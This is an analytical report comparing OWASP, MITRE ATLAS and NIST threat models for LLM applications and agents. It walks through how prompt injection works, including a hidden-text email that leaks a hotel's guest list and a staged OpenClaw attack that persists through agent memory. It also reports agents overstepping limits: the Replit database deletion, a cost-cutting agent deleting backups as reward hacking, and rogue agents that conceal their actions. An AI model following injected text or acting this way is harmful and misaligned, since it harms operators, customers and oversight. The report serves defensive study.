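# What published threat models for LLM applications include and leave out

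## What a threat model contains and which documents are compared

A threat model is a structured statement of what a system must protect, from whom or what, and how harm could occur. Software engineers have written threat models for more than 25 years, at first only for their own use. Large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, now answer customers, write code and operate browsers. Standards bodies, open-source projects and AI companies have published threat models for applications that use them. A customer deciding whether to give such an application access to its email or money often has little other information. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) point out in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that a buyer of closed-source software who has no threat model to read can only assume that the maker anticipated every threat.

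The threats these documents omit therefore matter about as much as the ones they list. Three possible omissions deserve particular attention: misuse by insiders, harmful model behaviour that no attacker caused, and effects that carry over from one use of an application to the next. Each document's purpose partly determines whether these are real omissions and why they occur.

### The four questions

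Threat modelling is the work that produces a threat model. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, has a short definition: analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. In practice the analysis comes down to four questions:

- What is the team working on?
- What could go wrong with it?
- How will the team respond to each of those problems?
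- Has the team done all this well enough?

The standard wording, which begins "What are we working on?", took shape between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) defends it in detail in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, arguing that "What are we building?" would push a team to analyse everything it has ever made, whereas "working on" keeps attention on the part still changing. The second question is deliberately loose so that people without security training can answer it. In response to the third, a team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. Shostack's own version of the last question omits the word "enough", which the Manifesto group added with beginners in mind.

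The four responses matter to outside readers of a finished threat model because a threat may be missing as a result of one of them. The team may have removed the feature that caused the threat, accepted the risk, or left the problem to the customer. It may also never have thought of the threat. Readers can't tell which of these happened unless the team wrote it down.

### A small example

A hotel might use an assistant to handle its reservations mailbox. The assistant reads customer email, queries a booking database and sends messages. When a guest asks to arrive later, the assistant finds the booking, checks for a free room and replies. The assistant is an agent, meaning an application in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The hotel is the operator, the organisation that configures and runs the agent.

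An asset is something worth protecting. Here the assets include the guests' personal data, the database password and the ability to write in the hotel's name. An adversary is a person or organisation that tries to cause harm, such as a fraudster who wants to send guests false payment requests. A reservations clerk who sells the guest list is also an adversary, and is an insider, which means someone at the provider, the operator or a supplier who misuses legitimate access. A trust boundary is a line in the system where data or commands need checking before anything relies on them. One runs between the incoming mail and the assistant, and another between the assistant's queries and the database.

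A failure mode is a way the system can cause harm, with or without an adversary. For example, with no attacker involved, the assistant might confuse two guests called Martin and send one of them the other's itinerary. This is model misbehaviour, which covers cases where the model makes a mistake, goes beyond what the user allowed or pursues a goal of its own.

An attack can also cause harm in a later session. A session is one continuous run of a conversation or task, after which the application normally discards the working context. Persistent memory is stored text or settings that the application loads into later sessions, such as a note that a certain guest always pays by invoice. If an email caused the application to store a false note, the harm may come weeks later.

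To find failure modes, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six categories that came out of Microsoft. Shostack (2007), then at the company, set each category beside the security property it violates. Applied to the hotel, they look like this:

- Spoofing is impersonating someone or something else, against authentication: a fraudster writes from an address that resembles a guest's.
- Tampering is modifying data or code, against integrity: an outsider alters the dates of a booking.
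- Repudiation is claiming not to have performed an action, against non-repudiation: a guest denies having cancelled, and the hotel has no log to consult.
- Information disclosure is exposing information to someone with no right to see it, against confidentiality: a stranger obtains the list of Friday's arrivals.
- Denial of service is denying or degrading service to users, against availability: thousands of long emails keep the assistant busy while real guests wait.
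- Elevation of privilege is gaining capabilities without authorisation, against the property of authorisation: a guest's email triggers a database query that only staff may run.

How well STRIDE covers failures without an attacker depends on whose definitions one uses. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool documentation defines tampering as "malicious modification", which would exclude an assistant that changes the wrong booking by mistake. Shostack's chart does not require malice. Even under this broader definition, an assistant's promise of a refund the hotel never offered does not fit well into any of the six categories. Other checklists serve other purposes, such as LINDDUN, which MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* recommends for privacy.

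*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, July 2026) proposes a separate list of eight threats for the parts of a system that contain an LLM: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Only prompt injection needs an attacker by definition, which is a large and recent shift for a method rooted in STRIDE.

### What a language model changes

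Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When the hotel's website looks up a booking, it can use a parameterised query, which sends the database a fixed command and, separately, whatever the guest typed in the name field. The database then never executes the contents of that field, even if the guest typed a command there.

An LLM has no equivalent. The application joins the hotel's instructions, the text of the email and the database's reply into a single prompt, and the model computes a likely next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, traces the central weakness of LLM applications to this mixing of instructions and data.

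The weakness is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads. In the hotel's case, an email about parking also contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to look up everyone arriving on Friday and send the list to an outside address. The application pastes the whole email into the prompt, and the model outputs a database query, which the application runs. The names come back into the prompt, the model writes a message containing them, and the application sends it, even though the database and the mail server have both worked as designed.

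David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges induces to act for them. Programmers can fix the classical cases, but an LLM, on this account, is "inherently confusable", and the known countermeasures (detecting suspicious text, training models to rank instructions above data, marking which passages are data) make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and limit that with ordinary code. One simple rule is to limit a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the hotel would let a stranger do, which blocks the theft of the arrivals list. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, since most guests write from addresses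 that prove little about who they are.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". A month later, Constantin (2026) described in *AI agent security* how four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

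An older analysis, *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, still offers useful vocabulary for three positions a model can occupy in a threat model. The model is an asset when attackers want its hidden prompt, its weights (the numbers that training produces) or the computing power behind it. It is a control when the operator relies on it to enforce a rule, as the hotel does if only a sentence in the prompt protects one guest's data from another guest. It is also a possible source of harm, or "threat actor", so Brauchler advised giving it no access that one would not give an attacker.

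The label "threat actor" covers both hostile input and model malfunction, which need different defences. Most of Brauchler's attacks start with hostile input, but the analysis also describes a factory where a model malfunctions and fails to halt production when conditions threaten lives. A separate mechanical or software check would help there, but filtering the input would not. Nor would filtering the hotel's mailbox prevent the mix-up between the two Martins. Even rare failures of this kind can matter in a product with global use, where behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day, according to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*.

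### Five kinds of document

Kohnfelder and Shostack identify a threat model by its content, whatever its title. It can be an analysis paper, an operations guide or the rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. For LLM applications, it is useful to distinguish five kinds of threat model.

A threat catalogue is a list of threats meant for use on many systems. Examples are OWASP's top-ten lists and ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques against AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE. Catalogues remind teams what to look for and give them shared names for it. They also help teams analyse incidents afterwards. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains how MITRE staff mapped incidents in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to ATLAS techniques and worked out which ones attackers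 depend on. A catalogue cannot settle which threats apply to the hotel, because that depends on the system's use and design. For this reason, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) sort threats by scenario in *LLM in the Middle*.

A project threat register lists the threats to one project and ties them to its components. OpenClaw's register covers the agent runtime, the messaging channels and the add-on marketplace, among other parts, and lists nothing as out of scope. However, its stated purpose is to document adversarial threats, so a harmful act with no attacker behind it can fall outside the register even though no line excludes it.

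A product security design is a vendor's account of how one product resists attack, such as Google's for the browsing agent in Chrome. It is written to explain design choices to customers and researchers, so it probably contains more about threats the vendor can address.

A privacy architecture sets out how a service keeps users' data from everyone else, including the company that runs the service. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Meta's threat model for Private Processing, the system behind AI features in WhatsApp. A document of this kind can hardly leave out insiders, because the design must also keep users' data from the company's own staff.

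A report scope is the set of rules a vendor or project uses to decide which security reports it accepts as vulnerabilities. With these rules, the people who sort incoming reports don't have to argue each case afresh. If the scope excludes an issue, they won't treat it as a flaw in the product. The issue may still cause real harm, and another document from the same company may cover it.

### Questions for comparing them

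Five questions suit all of these documents, in spite of their different purposes.

This report compares which adversaries and assets each document lists, and which failures it includes that need no attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven adversaries, from the ordinary user who can only send prompts, through the outsider who plants text for the model to retrieve, to the insider with access to logs, stored data and settings. The assets are usually data and credentials, but Microsoft adds users' safety, their trust in the output and the integrity of the agent's actions.

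A threat model may cover harm only until the session ends, or it may also cover harm from a planted instruction that enters persistent memory and reaches other users. Brauchler used the term "persistent worlds" for applications in which one user's input can reach another user's model. Kohnfelder and Shostack regard explicit exclusions as a proper part of a threat model, and one of their examples is insider attack by administrators.

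A threat model can address a threat to different degrees. If the hotel's threat model didn't mention dishonest clerks, that would be silence. A remark that "staff accounts should have strong passwords" would be a passing mention. A statement that employees are outside the model would be an exclusion. In one respect the exclusion would be the most helpful of the three, because the reader would know to look for protection elsewhere.

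An internal threat model may be fuller than the published one. An omission is therefore good evidence that customers can't learn about a threat from the published document, but much weaker evidence that the engineers failed to consider it. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise companies to reduce the level of detail, cut internal material and redact trade secrets before publishing. They would keep threats that the maker has fully mitigated but drop those that a redesign has eliminated. They concede that if a company redacts a threat it has already dealt with, the omission will look to outsiders like a real danger. The difference between internal and published threat models may narrow in Europe from late 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of many technology products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider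 this tantamount to requiring them to publish threat models.

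## OWASP's two top-ten lists

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of web security flaws, publishes two threat catalogues for applications built on language models. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications* first appeared in 2023, and its current edition came out on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits that edition to hundreds of AI security experts. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* appeared in December 2025. Neither list has legal force, but Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. A threat missing from both lists could therefore easily be missing from the questionnaire a hotel sends its software supplier.

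### The ten entries for LLM applications

The 2026 document has 122 pages where the previous edition had 46, by the count in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, but OWASP kept to ten entries. It put new attacks into existing entries because it saw no gain in splitting the list into thinner categories. Respan's descriptions of the entries show which assets are at stake and whether the harm needs an attacker:

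| Entry, in rank order | What it protects | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Control over the model's behaviour and anything its tools can reach | Usually |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential, regulated and proprietary data | No |
| 3. Excessive agency | Systems and records that the model can change | No |
| 4. Supply chain | The integrity of models, training data and add-on parts from outside | Usually |
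| 5. Data and model poisoning | The integrity of what the model learns from or retrieves | Yes |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | The operator's budget, the availability of the service, and the model itself against copying | Usually |
| 7. Misinformation | Decisions and automated steps that depend on the output | No |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Instructions, tool descriptions and any secrets in the prompt | Yes |
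| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Stored documents and the search that selects them | Usually |
| 10. Improper output handling | Browsers, servers and other software that receive the output | Usually |

Sensitive information disclosure covers any route by which data reaches an unauthorised place. The model's answers can leak data, but so can logs, tool-call arguments and even response times. The mix-up between the two Martins belongs under this entry, although nobody attacked the system.

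Excessive agency lets a model's faulty output do damage, whatever caused the fault. Respan gives three root causes. The assistant may have functions it doesn't need, such as deleting mail when it only has to read it. It may have permissions it doesn't need, such as a database account that can alter any booking. Or it may act without confirmation, for example by issuing refunds that no employee has approved. A fraudster could exploit any of these, and an ordinary error could do the same damage. In both cases, the remedy is conventional code that holds the credentials and checks each important action when the assistant attempts it.

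Misinformation is wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. OWASP called the entry "Overreliance" in 2023, which emphasised the user's behaviour. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that files a critical report about a vulnerability that doesn't exist, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

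The other seven entries mostly describe attacks, but some are defined broadly enough to include accidents. Respan summarises prompt injection as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A guest might cause this by innocently forwarding a newsletter with the line "reply to confirm your free upgrade". Vector and embedding weaknesses can also cause accidental harm. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and many applications compare embeddings to decide which stored documents to put into the prompt. If that search doesn't check permissions, one customer's question can retrieve another customer's files.

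Poisoning is harder to imagine without an adversary. Someone plants material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, and the model then works normally until a particular trigger appears, so routine tests don't detect the poisoning. Unbounded consumption mainly concerns attackers who trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing themselves, although a badly designed application could presumably run up the same bill without an attacker. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

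### How OWASP combined a vote with incident records

Earlier editions relied only on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It could classify 6,639 of them (86%); the rest had too little detail. The vote counted for three quarters of an entry's weight and the records for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP reasoned that this weighting lets the records move an entry by a tier when they differ widely from the vote, but keeps imperfect data from changing the list too much.

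The vote and the incident records produced very different rankings for two entries. Voters put prompt injection first, but the incident records alone would have left it outside the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Excessive agency, which ranked about the same in both, rose from sixth to third.

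Suppose OWASP simply averaged the two ranks with these weights, and misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the records. The records' 25% weight would then move it from 9 to 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its actual place. Prompt injection's first place is harder to explain this way. It came first in the vote and eleventh in the records, which averages 3.5, so an entry that came second in both would have overtaken it. OWASP therefore probably combined something more detailed than ranks, such as vote scores in which prompt injection led by a wide margin, or used its own judgment to keep prompt injection first. According to Invicti, prompt injection kept its place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low count in the records.

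### Does a "defense effect" explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. This argument has some merit, since the number of exploits recorded with defenses in place is a poor measure of what would happen without them.

But the defences are far from complete, as the successful attacks on AI agents in the summer of 2026 showed. If skilled people can still break in so easily, good defence seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

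The rival explanation is that public databases record some harms better than others. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. It sorts 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022 by how each event came to light. Of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or researchers' reports to vendors, only 5 involved actual harm. Of the other 202, which covered attacks observed in use and failures with no adversary, 179 involved actual harm. The overall share of harmful events, 38%, therefore depends heavily on how many records of each kind the collectors found.

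In one example of prompt injection, researchers demonstrated in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. A database of vulnerabilities would probably include it, but a database of harms might reasonably leave it out. OWASP's corpus draws on both kinds of database, so its counts combine reported flaws with harms that people suffered.

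People often learn of a wrong answer because it has already done damage. Kumar and colleagues have 36 records of a person acting on a model's output, and 31 involved actual harm. Such an event is newsworthy even without a new technique, and a victim has every reason to complain. A successful injection, though, can go unnoticed, especially if the attacker only wanted to copy data.

An incident can also fit two categories. An injected email that makes the hotel's assistant send out its guest list is both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information. If classifiers file it by its result, the records count it as a disclosure and not as an injection. This would help explain why disclosure ranked high in both the vote and the records. That ranking fits poorly with the defence effect, because companies were guarding against data leaks long before they had heard of prompt injection.

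Both explanations are probably partly right, but differences in recording seem to account for more of the pattern, because they explain both the high count for misinformation and the low count for injection. OWASP can't test its own explanation with an incident total, but it could compare applications that have strong defences with similar ones that don't, or count blocked attempts. Kumar and colleagues found that a single source could shift their own figures. Among records where a generative system itself acted, the share with actual harm was 24%, but it rose to 31% without the largest source and 40% without the ten largest.

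These doubts about the exact ranks do not undermine the more general finding that failures without an attacker are common in the records and that practitioners pay them less attention. In the registry, 92 of the 487 records had no adversary-supplied trigger, and 87 of those involved actual harm, which is almost half of the 184 harmful events in the collection. The collection is not a random sample and includes some physical machines as well as software, so the fraction is not a reliable rate. It is still large enough to make a threat model that lists only attackers look incomplete.

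### The model as component and as actor

The 2026 edition also draws a firmer boundary with the agentic list. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model is an actor, with tools it can call, memory that carries over between sessions and downstream consequences. For example, a model that only drafts replies for a hotel clerk is a component, while the reservations assistant is an actor because it queries the database and sends messages itself.

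Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP recommends reading both. Excessive agency is an odd case because it applies only to models with tools, yet the entry stays on the component list, with a cross-reference to the agentic list.

Both lists also cover persistent memory. According to Respan and Invicti, the LLM list's 2026 prompt injection entry includes injections that survive in memory and affect later sessions. Respan adds that the entry on vectors and embeddings covers agent memory when the application searches it by embedding. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* is therefore out of date when it justifies the separate agentic entry on memory by arguing that an ordinary prompt injection ends with the session and that the LLM list's threat model has no persistent state. A developer who reads only the LLM list will learn that planted text can persist, but the agentic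 list covers this more fully.

### The ten entries for agents

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers contributed to the agentic list, according to OWASP (2025). Its review board included people from the American standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Its entries carry the prefix ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. In their launch essay, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario matched most of the entries to real incidents.

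The first five entries cover ways to take over an agent or its resources:

- Agent goal hijack (ASI01) is the redirection of an agent's task, usually through prompt injection. The Copilot email is the example in the launch essay.
- Tool misuse (ASI02) is the harmful use of a tool the agent legitimately has.
- Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) includes leaked credentials that let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.
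- Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) concern parts the agent loads while it runs, such as plugins, where an attacker may have tampered with them.
- Unexpected code execution (ASI05) occurs when hostile text leads an agent to generate or run code on the operator's machines.

Two later entries concern groups of agents. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) covers forged, intercepted or altered messages between agents. Cascading failures (ASI08), in Microsoft's definition, begin with a single fault that spreads through agents, tools and workflows. The fault need not be an attack. If the hotel's assistant wrongly recorded a conference as cancelled, other agents working correctly from that record could cancel the food order and send the waiters home.

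Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) is the entry that deals most directly with effects that outlast a session. An attacker gets hostile content into a document store, conversation history, vector database or shared context that the agent will read again. The content may have no effect until later. If the hotel's assistant has stored a false note about who pays by invoice, the fraud takes place only when the company named in the note "books" forty rooms, and a filter that examines only the booking message will classify that message as harmless.

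*Bad Memory* (2026) compares memory poisoning to stored cross-site scripting. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The reflected form works once, when the victim opens a crafted link, while the stored form stays on the site and affects later visitors. *Bad Memory* acknowledges that OWASP lists memory poisoning as a distinct risk, but criticises the framework for concentrating on attacks within a session and offering no way to test whether an injection persists. The complaint about testing is fair, because developers use the document to plan their tests, but leaving out the threat altogether would be a much larger gap.

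Vectorize describes ASI06 as a class of attack in which adversarial content enters memory. This definition leaves a narrower gap for false memories that an assistant saves by mistake. An assistant might, perhaps, misread a guest's joke about never paying, save it as fact, and repeat the error every time the guest returns. No adversary supplied the content, so the case fits ASI06 poorly, but the consequences and much of the defence would be the same. The operator would still want a record of where each memory came from and a way to delete it.

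Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) concerns the person who approves an agent's actions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines it as attackers exploiting people's excessive trust through deception, emotional manipulation or false explanations. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds decision fatigue. For example, a manager who has approved two hundred sensible refund requests may not read the next one closely.

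Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the same entry without mentioning an attacker. In their version, confident, polished explanations mislead human operators into approving harmful actions. An honest but mistaken agent could produce such an explanation. It is unclear whether OWASP would put that case under ASI09 or treat it as misinformation, but one of the two lists covers it. Human approval, a common answer to excessive agency, can therefore fail.

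### Whether a rogue agent needs an attacker

Rogue agents (ASI10) is the entry closest to model misbehaviour, and sources describe it differently. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson for developers, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" and focuses on what happens after an agent's behaviour begins to drift. Microsoft refers to agents "drifting or being compromised". Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", where misalignment means that the agent pursues something other than what its operator intended.

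The examples are more informative than the definitions. Snyk describes a fictional agent called Indexer that maintains a company's search index. Indexer reads a planted document, written like an ordinary memo, that recommends judging documents by how often people open them. It starts ranking documents by that measure, and security warnings fall so low that employees no longer find them. An attacker may have started the process, but every action stays within the agent's permissions, and investigators find no exploit.

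PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes an agent that is told by an operator to minimise costs and deletes the production backups because that is the most effective way to do so. This case requires no planted document. It is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure it was given but defeats its purpose. PointGuard AI also says that an outside compromise "can initiate" the drift, which implies that other causes can too.

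The list's leaders do not treat a prior compromise as necessary for ASI10. Their example in the launch essay is the Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and no attacker was involved. The entry also covers compromised agents, and a reader who sees only the "malicious or compromised" wording could easily conclude that it covers nothing else.

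ASI10 covers some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. An agent that pursues a goal of its own clearly belongs there, and the Replit example suggests that one that oversteps its instructions does too. An agent that mixes up two guests fits better under misinformation or information disclosure in the LLM list, because its mistake involves neither drift nor concealment. Excessive agency, in the same list, covers the permissions that made the mistake harmful. Together, the two lists have a category for all three. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one agentic entry to each of their 451 records about software agents, and at least 56 of those records must be failures without an adversary. Their rules for assigning entries were broad and the entries overlap, so this shows that the categories are wide enough to include such failures, but not that a team using the list would have foreseen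 them.

### Insiders and third parties

Discussions of ASI10 often use the word "insider", usually to mean the agent. Palo Alto Networks calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats", and Snyk uses a similar expression. The comparison is reasonable, since an agent with valid credentials can do damage without breaking in, but it can easily lead readers to think the list covers dishonest employees when the passage is about software.

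Neither Respan's descriptions of the LLM entries nor the launch essay for the agentic list mentions human insiders. A summary could leave out a passing mention in a 122-page document, so this suggests that insiders get little emphasis but doesn't prove that they are omitted. Several entries cover what an insider might do, but a team working from them would have to identify the possible insiders itself. If a reservations clerk used the assistant to extract a guest list, the loss would count as information disclosure, and perhaps as privilege abuse if the assistant could see more than the clerk. If an engineer at a model supplier planted a backdoor, that would count as poisoning.

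Other work draws the boundary more explicitly. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which presents a way to trace an attack to the point where hostile data entered an application, places social engineering and insider threats outside the application. Its threat model assumes only two classes of attack, one of which is indirect prompt injection. That limit is sensible for a tracing tool, but a hotel that used it for its whole risk assessment would miss the risk that a clerk could be deceived or act maliciously.

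The entries partly cover third parties, who neither run nor use the application. Information disclosure covers regulated data no matter whose it is, so it includes the guests on Friday's list even if they have never written to the assistant. Misinformation could also harm a third party, such as someone a manager wrongly bans from the hotel because of what the assistant said. But the entries describe these harms mainly in terms of the application and the people who depend on it.

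The lists are less useful when the application works as designed but its user intends to harm someone else, such as a guest who has the assistant write threatening messages to a former partner. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised OWASP's lists for limited coverage of content safety, which deals with this kind of harmful output. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and its report predates the 2026 LLM list. Still, going by Respan's descriptions, none of the ten entries in that edition is about harmful content that a user requests on purpose.

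## MITRE ATLAS and the NIST documents

OWASP's lists name and rank each risk, but a security team also needs to know the steps an attacker takes, from first gaining access to stealing a database. MITRE built ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to record those steps. The standards agency NIST has published a taxonomy of the same attacks, along with several documents that also cover failures no attacker caused.

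### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, an aim that an attacker has at some stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing credentials. The column lists techniques, which are ways to achieve that aim. Case studies show which techniques someone used against a particular system, and in what order.

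According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to the model, from sending queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparing the attack, such as by training a copy of the target model to practise on.

In 2020, Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched for requests that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve resources it should have refused. The team never touched the code, so a conventional review of the servers might well have found nothing wrong.

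The May 2026 release (2026.05) has about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, also counts 35 mitigations. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), so the number of techniques grew by about half in eight months. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), so it helps to name the release when citing a count.

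Much of this growth concerns agents. MITRE worked with the security firm Zenity on a group of agent techniques for the September 2025 release, and by February 2026 the catalogue had techniques for each of these:

- planting content in an agent's memory or its current conversation (AI Agent Context Poisoning)
- changing an agent's settings, for example to switch off its security features (Modify AI Agent Configuration)
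- collecting passwords and keys through an agent's tools (AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting)
- sending data out through those tools (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool)
- destroying data with them (Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation)

MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, and "realized" techniques have been seen in the wild. "Demonstrated" is the grade between the two.

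### One OpenClaw attack, stage by stage

In its report on OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) describes four attacks on the agent platform, dated between 25 January and 3 February. The last is the most useful here because its effects outlast the session. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a single web page could give an outsider lasting control of an agent. In ATLAS's terms, the attack has roughly four stages:

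1. **Initial access.** The agent opens a web page that contains the attacker's text. ATLAS calls this a drive-by compromise.
2. **Execution.** The text imitates the markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model, and the model calls a tool that can run commands without restriction. This is indirect prompt injection followed by tool invocation.
3. **Persistence.** The resulting script plants instructions that OpenClaw will load into future prompts. The closest technique is context poisoning.
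4. **Command and control.** The agent now takes new orders from a remote server, and the attacker no longer needs the web page.

The format works well for an attack like this because a defender can go through the stages and ask what would have stopped each one. If OpenClaw had blocked its most powerful tool whenever the model was processing text from a stranger, the attack would have ended at the second stage. If nothing the agent ran could alter later prompts, the attacker would probably have lost control when the session ended. MITRE lists mitigations beside most of the techniques and marks the others as still under investigation. For context poisoning, the mitigations include hardening the memory, logging, and separating the part of the agent that reads untrusted text from the part with high privileges.

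ATLAS therefore covers harm that carries over between sessions, as long as an attacker planted it. MITRE attributes the weakness to OpenClaw storing web pages, users' commands and add-on output in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how much to trust each one.

ATLAS covers insiders less thoroughly. Its techniques describe actions regardless of who performs them, so a dishonest reservations clerk could use several, and would start partway across the matrix because they already have a valid login. But none of the four OpenClaw cases involves an insider, so ATLAS has much the same weakness here as OWASP's lists.

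CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems". That is generous for the four OpenClaw cases, which were all carried out by researchers. One researcher found hundreds of control panels exposed on the internet and reached the credentials behind them. Others built a poisoned add-on as a proof of concept. This work shows that the attacks succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often criminals use them. MITRE proposes to rank vulnerabilities by how often techniques appear in its investigations, and to use a technique's maturity to estimate its likelihood. Four cases from ten days of research seem too few for that.

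MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but states that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. Presumably the seven were new only to the catalogue.

### An agent that deletes data by mistake

The database deletion in the Replit incident is hard to record as an ATLAS case study without inventing an attacker, because none was involved. The nearest technique is Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation, under the tactic Impact. It matches the damage, but a tactic is an adversary's aim, and nobody aimed to cause this damage. The columns for reconnaissance, initial access and persistence would also be empty.

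The OpenClaw report mentions the model's own behaviour once, in passing. Under supply chain compromise, MITRE notes that the agent uses a language model from an outside provider without checking the model's "safety alignment". But that heading implies that someone has tampered with the model.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's main document on attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the point in the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, whereas ATLAS arranges attacks by stage.

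The attacker's goal is the system property the attacker wants to violate. For generative AI, the goals are to disrupt availability, corrupt integrity, compromise privacy or misuse the model. One method can serve several goals. An email with hidden instructions could stop the hotel's assistant from answering, make it change a booking or make it send out Friday's arrivals list. The taxonomy's index therefore lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same reference number each time.

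NIST's concept of misuse partly fills a gap in OWASP's lists. A guest who tricks the assistant into writing threatening messages despite the model's restrictions would be an attacker in NIST's sense. If the assistant had no such restrictions and complied, it is less clear that this would be an attack.

Access is what the attacker can reach or change. A fraudster who can only write to the hotel has much less access than an engineer at the model's supplier who can alter the training data. Knowledge is what the attacker understands about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues give knowledge its own heading for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but not for generative ones, possibly because attacks on language models often consist of ordinary text, which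 anyone can write without seeing the weights.

These categories describe insiders better than ATLAS's stages do, because an insider is an attacker with unusual access and knowledge. A team that asked "who could change the documents the assistant retrieves?" would soon think of the hotel's own staff.

The taxonomy explicitly excludes failures that involve no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but rule those flaws out of scope. An index entry called "Misaligned Outputs" could mislead a hurried reader, because "misaligned" doesn't seem to have its usual AI safety meaning here. The entry appears in a list of attacks, under integrity violations, so it probably means output that an attacker caused.

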